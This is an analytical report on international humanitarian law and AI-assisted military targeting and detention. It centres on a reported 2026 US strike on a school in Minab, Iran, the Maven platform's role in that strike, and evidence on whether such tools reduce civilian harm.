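Militaries adopt AI decision-support systems largely to save time, but verifying a target and estimating civilian harm both take time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take despite the pressure to act quickly. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the article as customary law, which also binds the United States. It applies the article to the attack on the school in Minab, the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war with Iran.

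### What Article 57 requires

Article 57(1) requires militaries to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all their operations. Just Security interprets this duty as applying throughout planning and execution, not only when someone approves a strike. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) extends the duty to keeping target intelligence up to date, which begins years before an attack.

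Attackers must also choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. The means is the weapon, and the method is how they use it, including where they aim and when they attack. Bombing an office block at night endangers fewer people than bombing it at noon, but a block of flats may hold more people at night. Attackers must give civilians effective warning of any attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it, such as when the attack depends on surprise.

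Anyone able to stop an attack must cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees children in the yard of a supposed barracks must break off the attack, even if a general approved the target. This duty protects civilians only if the information reaches someone who can act on it in time. A headquarters that moves on to the next target without watching the last one will seldom learn that it should stop the attack.

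### Faster tools and the meaning of "feasible"

The duty to choose means and methods, like the duty to verify a target, extends only to what is feasible. Just Security accepts that the standard varies with the time and resources available, but argues that it always requires reasonably current data about the target.

Better tools can make more checks feasible. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to find and compare old and new images of one building, so that checking 1,000 buildings takes 1,000 hours. If software finds the images and marks the changes, and the analyst then needs only five minutes per building, the same check takes about 83 hours, which eight or nine people could finish in one long day. A commander who has this software and skips the check would struggle to argue that it was infeasible.

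Speed can also make it easier to stop an attack. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a US Air Force officer, cites a general's estimate that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A similar system could alert a crew that their target is a school.

However, IHL does not require a military to buy such software, and a military that has it may use the time it saves to produce more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators get very little time to review each one.

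Woodcock and Dorsey worry that speed will lower the standard for precautions. If fast, AI-assisted operations become normal, a check that slows them down may start to seem infeasible, and mistakes caused by skipping it may start to seem reasonable. They do not cite a court that has accepted this reasoning, and they insist that the duties stay the same. But officers judge feasibility long before any court does, and what they are used to will affect their judgement.

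### The school and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The news agency AP, which reconstructed the attack in July 2026, reports that some pupils were children of IRGC officers and others came from local families. All the pupils were civilians, including the officers' children.

The school building had once belonged to the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth in 2017 imagery. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes an image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, of dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The Business Standard's *Bombed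 Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a US database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. The database still listed the building as military. According to most accounts, it was recorded as part of the base, but one person told the Washington Post that it was listed as a factory.

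In a documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, a former DIA analyst said internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said many records went years without review and managers accepted this. Under the rules he described, a target last reviewed in 2016 was due for review again by 2021 at the latest.

A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the staff who develop targets never learned of it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, which reported that the analyst made the discovery in 2019 but entered it in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database.

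Even without that note, users had reason to distrust the record. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, so commanders could have seen them without knowing that this building was a school.

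The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts also stopped the office's work on no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Staff already knew the list was out of date.

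### The morning of 28 February

The attack took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. US officials said the air strikes began at 9.45 local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools were closing.

The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. But a father who lost two sons told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11.20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. He said two more explosions followed within five or ten seconds.

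Experts identified the missiles as Tomahawks, US cruise missiles that Iran and Israel do not have. Airwars (2026) counts at least two that hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, while Just Security counts three on the school compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were highly accurate and had not gone astray.

The counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. When AP published its reconstruction, Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. *The Children of Minab* (Mohammadi, 2026), first published in the Iranian newspaper Sharq, gives a higher total but fewer pupils. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the figures of a UN mission that investigated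 the strike.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN mission, in Global Issues | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Mohammadi | 168 | 110 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in The Washington Post | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | At least 182 | At least 168 |

The last row probably results from a misunderstanding. In a statement published by OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights chief gave 168 as the reported total of pupils, teachers and others. Airwars also puts the upper limit for all deaths at 168. Airwars's count of children is the most reliable because it is based on names.

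### The investigations

President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles. In March a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Admiral Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and Trump said in June that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

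An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, and Central Command kept it. By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released the findings, according to O'Connor. By contrast, the Defense Department accepted responsibility less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

The delay also affected later attacks. By early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. CNN's sources said Central Command allowed only a few officers to see what the people involved had told investigators, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the usual assessment and needed more time because the failures went back years.

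The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, US forces aimed at the building itself and were reckless about what it was, which is different from finding that they knew children were inside. The mission also called the strike a war crime, which is a separate question of criminal liability.

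The mission asked to meet US officials but received no reply, so it had to infer what they knew. Its finding on verification relies less on inference, because anyone who looked could see how the building was used.

### Competing accounts of AI's part

In March, officials attributed the strike to an old label and ordinary human error, and doubted that new technology had caused it. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this site was not already on one.

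The same article reported that Maven had suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates during the planning. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both can be true, since a person can approve a site that software recommends.

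According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Maven had helped to cut the time staff spent building and vetting lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

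Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

The March account deals mostly with where the false label came from, and the September account with why nobody caught it. The label identifying the school as a naval building was years old, so software did not create the error. But Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old record without checking it, the platform may have lent the record "a false aura of analytical confidence".

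Each party has a reason to favor its own account. Officials who skipped a check may prefer to blame the software, and Palantir has a product to defend. The inquiry's report could settle what Maven displayed about the building, but only the Pentagon can release it.

If Bloomberg's account is right, some staff relied on Maven to catch bad intelligence, though its supplier did not consider this its job, and the intelligence may never have been checked. The people planning and approving the attack had a legal duty to check it, and they could not meet that duty by assuming that the software had a function they had never tested.

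### Which precaution would have caught the error

| Precaution | What reportedly happened | Would it have prevented the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care in keeping records | The old label remained for about ten years, and the 2019 finding never reached the main database | Yes, if anyone had corrected the record |
| Verification before approval | Planners used the old record despite warnings about its age | Yes, if anyone had looked at recent images |
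| Choice of weapon | Accurate missiles hit the building | No, because the building was the target |
| Choice of time | The missiles hit on a school morning | Mostly, if the attack had come at night |
| Cancelling or suspending | Several missiles hit about an hour or more after the war began | Only if someone had learned of the school in time |

Verification before approval was the last dependable chance to catch the mistake. An analyst who saw only the image of people in the courtyard might have taken them for recruits, but the playground, public entrance and school website made that unlikely to be correct. Planners could have found this evidence without a spy or a special sensor, and they should have known from the warnings about old data that such a check was necessary. On these facts, the attackers failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not Maven contributed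 to the strike.

Correcting the database earlier would have been better still, because it would have protected the school in every later plan. The 2019 finding shows that a correct observation has no effect until someone records it where planners will see it. A no-strike entry could also have protected the school if planners had checked it.

The accuracy of the missiles did not protect anyone, because precision only reduces harm around the chosen target. If planners had known about the school, they would have had to consider smaller warheads, aimpoints further from the fence and a time outside school hours for any attack on the base next door.

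Striking a supposed workplace or store at night can reduce harm even when the record is wrong, because a school or clinic that planners don't know about is less likely to be full of people then. This does not work as a general rule, since a building that planners mistake for a warehouse may be a home, where people are likely to be at night.

The duty to suspend is the hardest to apply. Operators can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk in flight, but nobody had a reason to do so while the file described a military building. The chance to stop the attack after the first missile depended on the interval before the next. If the father's estimate of five or ten seconds is right, nobody could have assessed the first explosion before the second. In Just Security's account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and phoned their parents before the next one hit. That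 would have taken minutes, and someone watching might have stopped the remaining missiles. AP and Airwars place the calls to parents before the attack, which fits the father's estimate better.

### When the attacker sets the pace

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The Washington Institute puts the total at more than 13,000 within 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Unless that figure includes Israeli strikes, it is hard to reconcile with Central Command's count of 5,500 by 11 March, twelve days into the war.

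An average of 86 seconds between targets does not show how long staff had to check each one, because many checks could take place before the war. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report, an order for an extensive assault in late February left staff far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

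A military can have good reasons for attacking many targets at once, since surprise gives the enemy less chance to move its forces or fire back. Two people familiar with Maven's use told the Washington Post that its speed had reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike. Such considerations affect which precautions are feasible. A commander may have only seconds when a mobile launcher is about to fire, and the law does not require a check that would delay the attack until after the launch.

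None of this explains why a fixed building with an old record had to be among the targets on the first morning. The planners could have left it off the list, attacked the rest of the base, or postponed this target until someone had looked at a new image. Any of these choices would have preserved most of the surprise. Defending the strike would require showing that destroying this building at once was worth forgoing the check, and no public account of the strike contains that argument.

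Article 57 does not address attackers that create their own shortage of time. An officer who receives 1,000 targets and a deadline arguably has to do only what is possible before the deadline, because feasibility depends on the circumstances as they are. That may be a fair standard for the officer, but it is a poor one for the state, which chose the deadline, the number of targets and the size of the staff. One can argue that the duty of constant care covers those choices too, though this is not a settled rule. A military could then plead lack of time when the enemy or the situation imposes the pace, but not when it could have attacked fewer targets or started later with little disadvantage.

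The cut in staff weakens the plea that review was infeasible. If every target needed a 15-minute review by a civilian-harm specialist, ten people could review 1,000 targets in 25 hours each, or about three working days. One person would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The review was feasible with the old team and became infeasible because the Pentagon cut staff.

### What Central Command changed

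After the strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to make dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence, meaning public material such as websites and maps, and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

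These changes address the error in Minab quite directly. A program that compared the DIA's label with a current image and the school's website would have found a contradiction. Public material is especially useful because it does not come from the database that contains the mistake. The changes also make it harder for the US military to call such a check infeasible in future, since it now has a tool designed for that purpose.

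However, Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags an old label and nobody updates the record, the label remains for the next planner, who may use another system. In much the same way, the 2019 finding did not reach planners.

A flag also does not prevent a strike. According to CNN's sources, the databases already contained warnings before the attack on Minab, and commanders bypassed them. They could bypass a new warning from Maven too, particularly if the software also flags hundreds of harmless discrepancies. A stricter procedure would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had examined a recent image and recorded what the building was being used for. That would take time, and commanders bypassed the earlier warnings to save time.

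Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Central Command has now asked for some. Lewis also stressed that a military has to assess the effects of operations that use AI to know whether its tools make things better or worse. Central Command has published no figures on how many wrong targets the new functions have found, how many they have missed, or how often commanders have gone ahead despite a flag.

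## Whether these tools save or cost civilian lives

Supporters of military AI have claimed for years that these tools should save civilian lives because better information leads to fewer mistakes. Central Command's changes to Maven after the strike on Minab reflect this claim. There are good reasons to think the tools could save lives, but supporters have published little evidence that they do. In a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived, civilian deaths were higher afterwards.

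### How software could protect civilians

The ICRC warns about over-reliance on these tools, but it also lists ways careful use could reduce harm. Software could gather public information about where civilians are in a city, track groups of them as they move, alert troops to their presence, and recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and ambulances. It could also help staff choose a weapon that would do less damage around the target.

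*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes software that Palantir sells to search a circle around each proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. The software always searches the US No Strike List, but that list can be out of date, so a military can add phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid groups. A second tool uses AI to look for signs of civilians in this added material, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each sign. The military chooses the size of the circle, the sources and the number of checks, so a search may find no civilians only because someone chose a small circle or old data.

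Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict told the magazine that AI could also predict more accurately how a weapon would damage infrastructure, taking account of local building materials and terrain.

For *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), the US research organisation CNA reviewed thousands of incidents, including some in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, to find out how military operations had harmed civilians and which of these problems AI might address. In one incident, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. A program that compared the pilot's aimpoint with the reported position of the threat might have caught the mistake.

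After Minab, an article in Lawfare argued that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm and that the fault lies in how it selects targets.

### The evidence supporters offer

Palantir's engineers told the magazine what their software can do, but gave no figures for civilian deaths it had prevented. People who worked on Maven have mostly offered judgements about single incidents. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, cites one team member who blamed Google's resistance to the project for the ten civilian deaths in the 2021 Kabul drone strike. He believed AI on the drone's video feed would have prevented them. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, said an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

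Both are guesses about what would have happened. The replayed drone video, in which Maven spotted a shepherd sooner than an analyst had, is better evidence because someone ran the software. But one video does not show how often the software would miss a shepherd, or whether a crew would hold fire after seeing the alert.

A Google engineer who had opposed the company's role complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks it is easy to say how, because software can spot civilians that people miss, but he considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

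### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia was one of the first places where US forces used Maven in the field. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used data from the monitoring group Airwars to compare the two years before the system arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published a partner version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The counts below come from a summary of that version, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is derived from the other rows.

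| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

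Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not say that Maven caused the increase, and he names other factors that contributed to it. Chance may also explain part of the increase. If the underlying risk of a strike harming civilians had not changed, a gap as wide as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would still appear about a quarter of the time with so few strikes. The figures therefore do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, and they are only weak evidence that it made each strike more dangerous.

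Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians when wars happen. The reply quoted in Bot Mutiny does not address the counts.

### What else changed in Somalia

The most important alternative explanation for the result is that the United States loosened its rules on strikes. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reports that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a requirement that commanders be nearly certain a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that his forces began making strikes they would not have made before. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders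 approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

Looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software. They also make the comparison less clear, because they were in force for the last nine months of the period before Maven. It would be better to check for a second change in December 2017, after the new rules had taken effect, but nine months may include too few strikes to show one.

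Forces that received Maven also did not always use it. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could help them detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Forces therefore probably carried out some of the 153 strikes without Maven, and which strikes used it remains classified.

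The death counts depend on which reports Airwars includes. Common Dreams cites an Airwars minimum of 92 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, fewer than the 104 in Shabibi's study, which covers only four of those years. The study probably includes reports that the stricter minimum excludes. Official figures can't replace these counts. By early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians in Somalia, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139.

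### When the military does not know whether it used AI

Secrecy is part of the problem, but the military may not have the information either. In February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later accepted responsibility for his death.

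When journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that Airwars staff have read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and that none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. The assessments therefore cannot show whether strikes that used AI harmed more or fewer civilians than other strikes.

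### The van at Barisha

The strike near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, is a rare case in which outsiders know something about what Maven did. On 26 October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

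The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed. Barakat told NPR, the US public radio network, that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and did not know that Baghdadi was there. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards US forces.

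The Pentagon has maintained that it harmed no civilians in the Baghdadi raid. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reports that the military called the dead men combatants but had found no weapons. NPR (2023) obtained confidential documents that revealed flaws in the Pentagon's account. An Airwars employee describes the military's 14-page review in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. The reviewers had evidence from NPR and Airwars, including Barakat's testimony, but still concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

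Maven's detection would count as a success in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle on the road. But it did not show who was inside or what they intended, and people judged that under pressure during a raid. If Barakat is right, better detection led to the deaths of two civilians whom US forces might otherwise not have noticed, while if McKenzie is right, it protected American soldiers. The same function could warn a crew about a family on the road, so its effect on civilians depends on how people respond to a detection.

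### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

A tool can make each strike safer and still increase the total harm. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and 10 of them hit the wrong person or building. Software then halves the error rate to 5 per cent and lets the force strike ten times as often. The force now makes 50 mistaken strikes a month. To keep the number at 10, it would have to cut the error rate to 1 per cent.

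The same reasoning applies to Somalia, where the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the minimum death toll at 25, but they rose by about a third.

The scale of the Iran war makes even small error rates serious. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. A 1 per cent error rate would mean 135 strikes on the wrong target. Hudson objects that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

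A tool that protects civilians may lead to more strikes. David Deptula, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days because some strikes required certainty of no collateral damage. Software that checks for civilians faster could shorten the wait and allow attacks that the old procedure would have prevented. Israel used to run out of targets in Gaza, but it attacked roughly 25,000 there in just over two months, and Just Security attributes this partly to AI.

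More strikes do not always mean more deaths overall, because a strike may kill fighters who would have attacked civilians, or replace shelling that would have done more damage. Deptula asks how many people died because restrictive rules led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Such deaths belong in the total, but they are much harder to count than deaths caused by strikes. Al-Shabab, the main armed group the United States was fighting in Somalia, carried out nearly 900 attacks on civilians between the escalation of 2017 and early 2020, killing almost 2,000 people. Nobody knows how many attacks it would have carried out without the strikes.

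Deptula also said he would not use these civilian-protection tools in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and little risk to civilians around the most important ones. An unnamed US defence official told the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much greater risk. If Deptula's view prevailed, then during its most intense periods of striking, a military could keep using AI to produce targets but stop using it to look for civilians.

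### Targets outpacing review

In November 2026 the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, reported that AI-assisted systems generate targets faster than people can validate them. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed six places where the organisation works: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. They conclude that this speed displaces procedural safeguards needed to comply with international humanitarian law. If reviewers therefore give each target less attention, this can undo the software's intended gains in accuracy.

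The review identifies patterns across conflicts but does not isolate the effect of AI on civilian deaths. It also finds many other causes of harm, including heavy explosives in populated areas, sieges and deliberate attacks on civilians. Drones, which can kill without AI, are the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the conflicts. Better targeting software would not protect people whom an armed force intends to harm.

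### Data that could settle the question

Researchers would first need, for each strike, a record of whether AI contributed, at which step, and how long a person spent checking its output. Keeping such records is feasible, since the NGA already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, which staff could copy into the strike file. The file should also state which rules of engagement applied, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of looser rules for that of the software.

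Judging whether these tools save or cost civilian lives would also require reliable counts of the dead. Investigators inspected the site in only 16 per cent of 228 US military investigations from 2002 to 2015, and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent, according to an analysis cited by The Intercept. Africa Command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses.

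Some official reporting has improved on that record. For 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in three incidents in Yemen, while Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a minimum of 224 across at least 30 incidents. But Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it has carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). Repeating Shabibi's comparison for the current campaign would therefore depend almost entirely on outside monitors.

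With such records, researchers could compare similar units working under the same rules, some with the software and some without. Maven's spread to more than 60 sites in 2018 may have created such groups, if some units received it well before others. The military could also run current software on video from past strikes, including strikes that harmed nobody, and count the civilians it finds and its false alarms.

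Those comparisons would measure the error rate. To estimate total harm, researchers would also need to know how many targets the force found only because of the software, how many of those it attacked, and how many civilians died in those attacks.

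## Deciding whom to detain, for how long and in what conditions

Detention involves a series of decisions, from a soldier's choice to hold someone at a checkpoint to the order that frees them, perhaps years later. The ICRC expects armed forces to use AI to help decide whom to detain and to help run detention facilities. In its view, only human authorities can properly decide whether to deprive someone of liberty and for how long. Armed forces have disclosed very little about using AI in detention, so much of the debate is about what such tools could do, and it draws on experience from civilian courts.

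### Capture and identification

Soldiers who capture someone first need to identify them, and many armed forces do this with biometrics, which are physical features such as fingerprints, irises and faces. Coalition forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from almost nine million people, and a US programme in Iraq enrolled about two million. In Afghanistan, staff checked detainees against watchlists and evidence of insurgent activity, which helped commanders decide whether to hold or release them. Jelena Pejic, a former ICRC legal adviser, writes in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that there is hardly any public record of other AI tools in military detention.

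Biometric checks can protect a detainee from mistaken identity. Lavender reportedly flagged men who shared a name and nickname with a fighter, and a fingerprint could tell such men apart. But a match shows only that the detainee is the person on the watchlist, and the entry may be wrong. Others can also gain control of the data, as the Taliban did with the US-built databases in 2021. Its fighters reportedly used them to find former members of the security forces and detain or execute them.

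Under Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention, a prisoner of war must give only basic details such as name, rank and serial number, and captors may not use coercion to learn more. Lawyers disagree about whether captors may compel a prisoner to provide biometric data. Some think this violates the spirit of the rule, while others accept it as a way to establish identity if it is humane and not punitive. US and Norwegian military manuals explicitly authorise or require it.

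Civilians may be held for some time between capture and a formal decision to intern them. *Civilian internment in international armed conflict* (Pejic, 2024) proposes a limit of two weeks, after which a civilian held for reasons related to the conflict should count as an internee unless the military has released them or named them as a criminal suspect. Software that logs the time of capture could alert staff as the limit approaches.

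### Prisoners of war

In a war between states, captured members of the enemy's armed forces are normally prisoners of war, but a captive's status is not always obvious. Suppose soldiers capture a man in civilian clothes who has fired at them and says he belongs to a militia attached to the enemy's army. If there is doubt about his status, Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention gives him the protection of a prisoner of war until a competent tribunal decides. Software could search for his name in personnel lists captured from the enemy, but failing to find it would not remove the doubt, because the lists may be incomplete.

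Captors do not need to show that a prisoner of war is dangerous in order to hold him. Article 21 of the Third Geneva Convention allows them to intern him, and Article 118 requires them to release and repatriate him without delay after active hostilities end. Until then, they may hold an army cook for as long as a sniper. A risk score therefore has almost no role here, because it would not change when the captors must release him.

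### Civilians who pose a threat

The Fourth Geneva Convention sets the main rules on interning civilians in international conflicts (Orkin, 2024, *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention*). Article 42 allows a state to intern enemy civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". In occupied territory, Article 78 requires "imperative reasons of security". Internment is the most severe security measure the Convention allows, so officials must consider whether a milder one, such as ordering someone to live in a particular place, would be enough.

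People a state interns on its own territory are entitled under Article 43 to have a court or administrative board reconsider their internment as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. In occupied territory, Article 78 provides for an appeal and then a review every six months if possible. Each review must establish whether the original reasons for internment still exist, according to *GC IV*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. Article 132 requires release as soon as those reasons no longer exist.

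Article 75(3) of Additional Protocol I also requires captors to tell detainees promptly, in a language they understand, why they are being held. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its government said in 2011 it would apply the principles of Article 75 to detainees in international conflicts out of a sense of legal obligation.

| | Prisoner of war | Civilian in an international conflict | Detainee in a non-international conflict |
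|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for holding the person | Membership of the enemy's forces | An individual security threat | No treaty rule defines one |
| Regular review | Not required | Promptly, then about every six months | No treaty rule of IHL requires it |
| Release | When active hostilities end | When the reasons cease, and after hostilities at the latest | When the reasons cease, in the ICRC's view |

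### Conflicts with armed groups

Common Article 3 protects detainees in non-international conflicts from murder, torture, hostage-taking and humiliating treatment, and prohibits sentences without a fair trial. It does not list the grounds on which a state may intern someone. Additional Protocol II mentions internment and sets standards of treatment, but does not list grounds either.

States and lawyers disagree about where the power to intern comes from in these conflicts. The ICRC considers it inherent in IHL but says the grounds and procedures need a further legal basis, such as national legislation. Others argue that a rule on how to treat detainees does not authorise anyone to detain them. The United States relies on a 2001 law authorising force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. In a 2017 case about Afghanistan, the UK Supreme Court held that UN Security Council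 resolutions provided the power.

Governments sometimes apply the reasoning behind prisoner-of-war detention to members of armed groups and hold them until the conflict ends, which may take decades. Trumbull objects in the Virginia Journal of International Law that states may hold prisoners of war for the whole conflict only because released soldiers have a legal duty to return to the fighting. Members of armed groups usually have no such duty, so the case for holding one depends more on what that person would do if released.

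The United States has made such judgements about thousands of people. *Predicting Enemies* (Deeks, 2018) describes review boards at Guantanamo Bay and in Iraq and Afghanistan that considered whether each detainee remained a threat. A 2009 policy for the Bagram prison in Afghanistan also required an assessment of the detainee's potential for rehabilitation. But according to Bridgeman (2019), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the US government has treated these reviews as discretionary rather than required by IHL.

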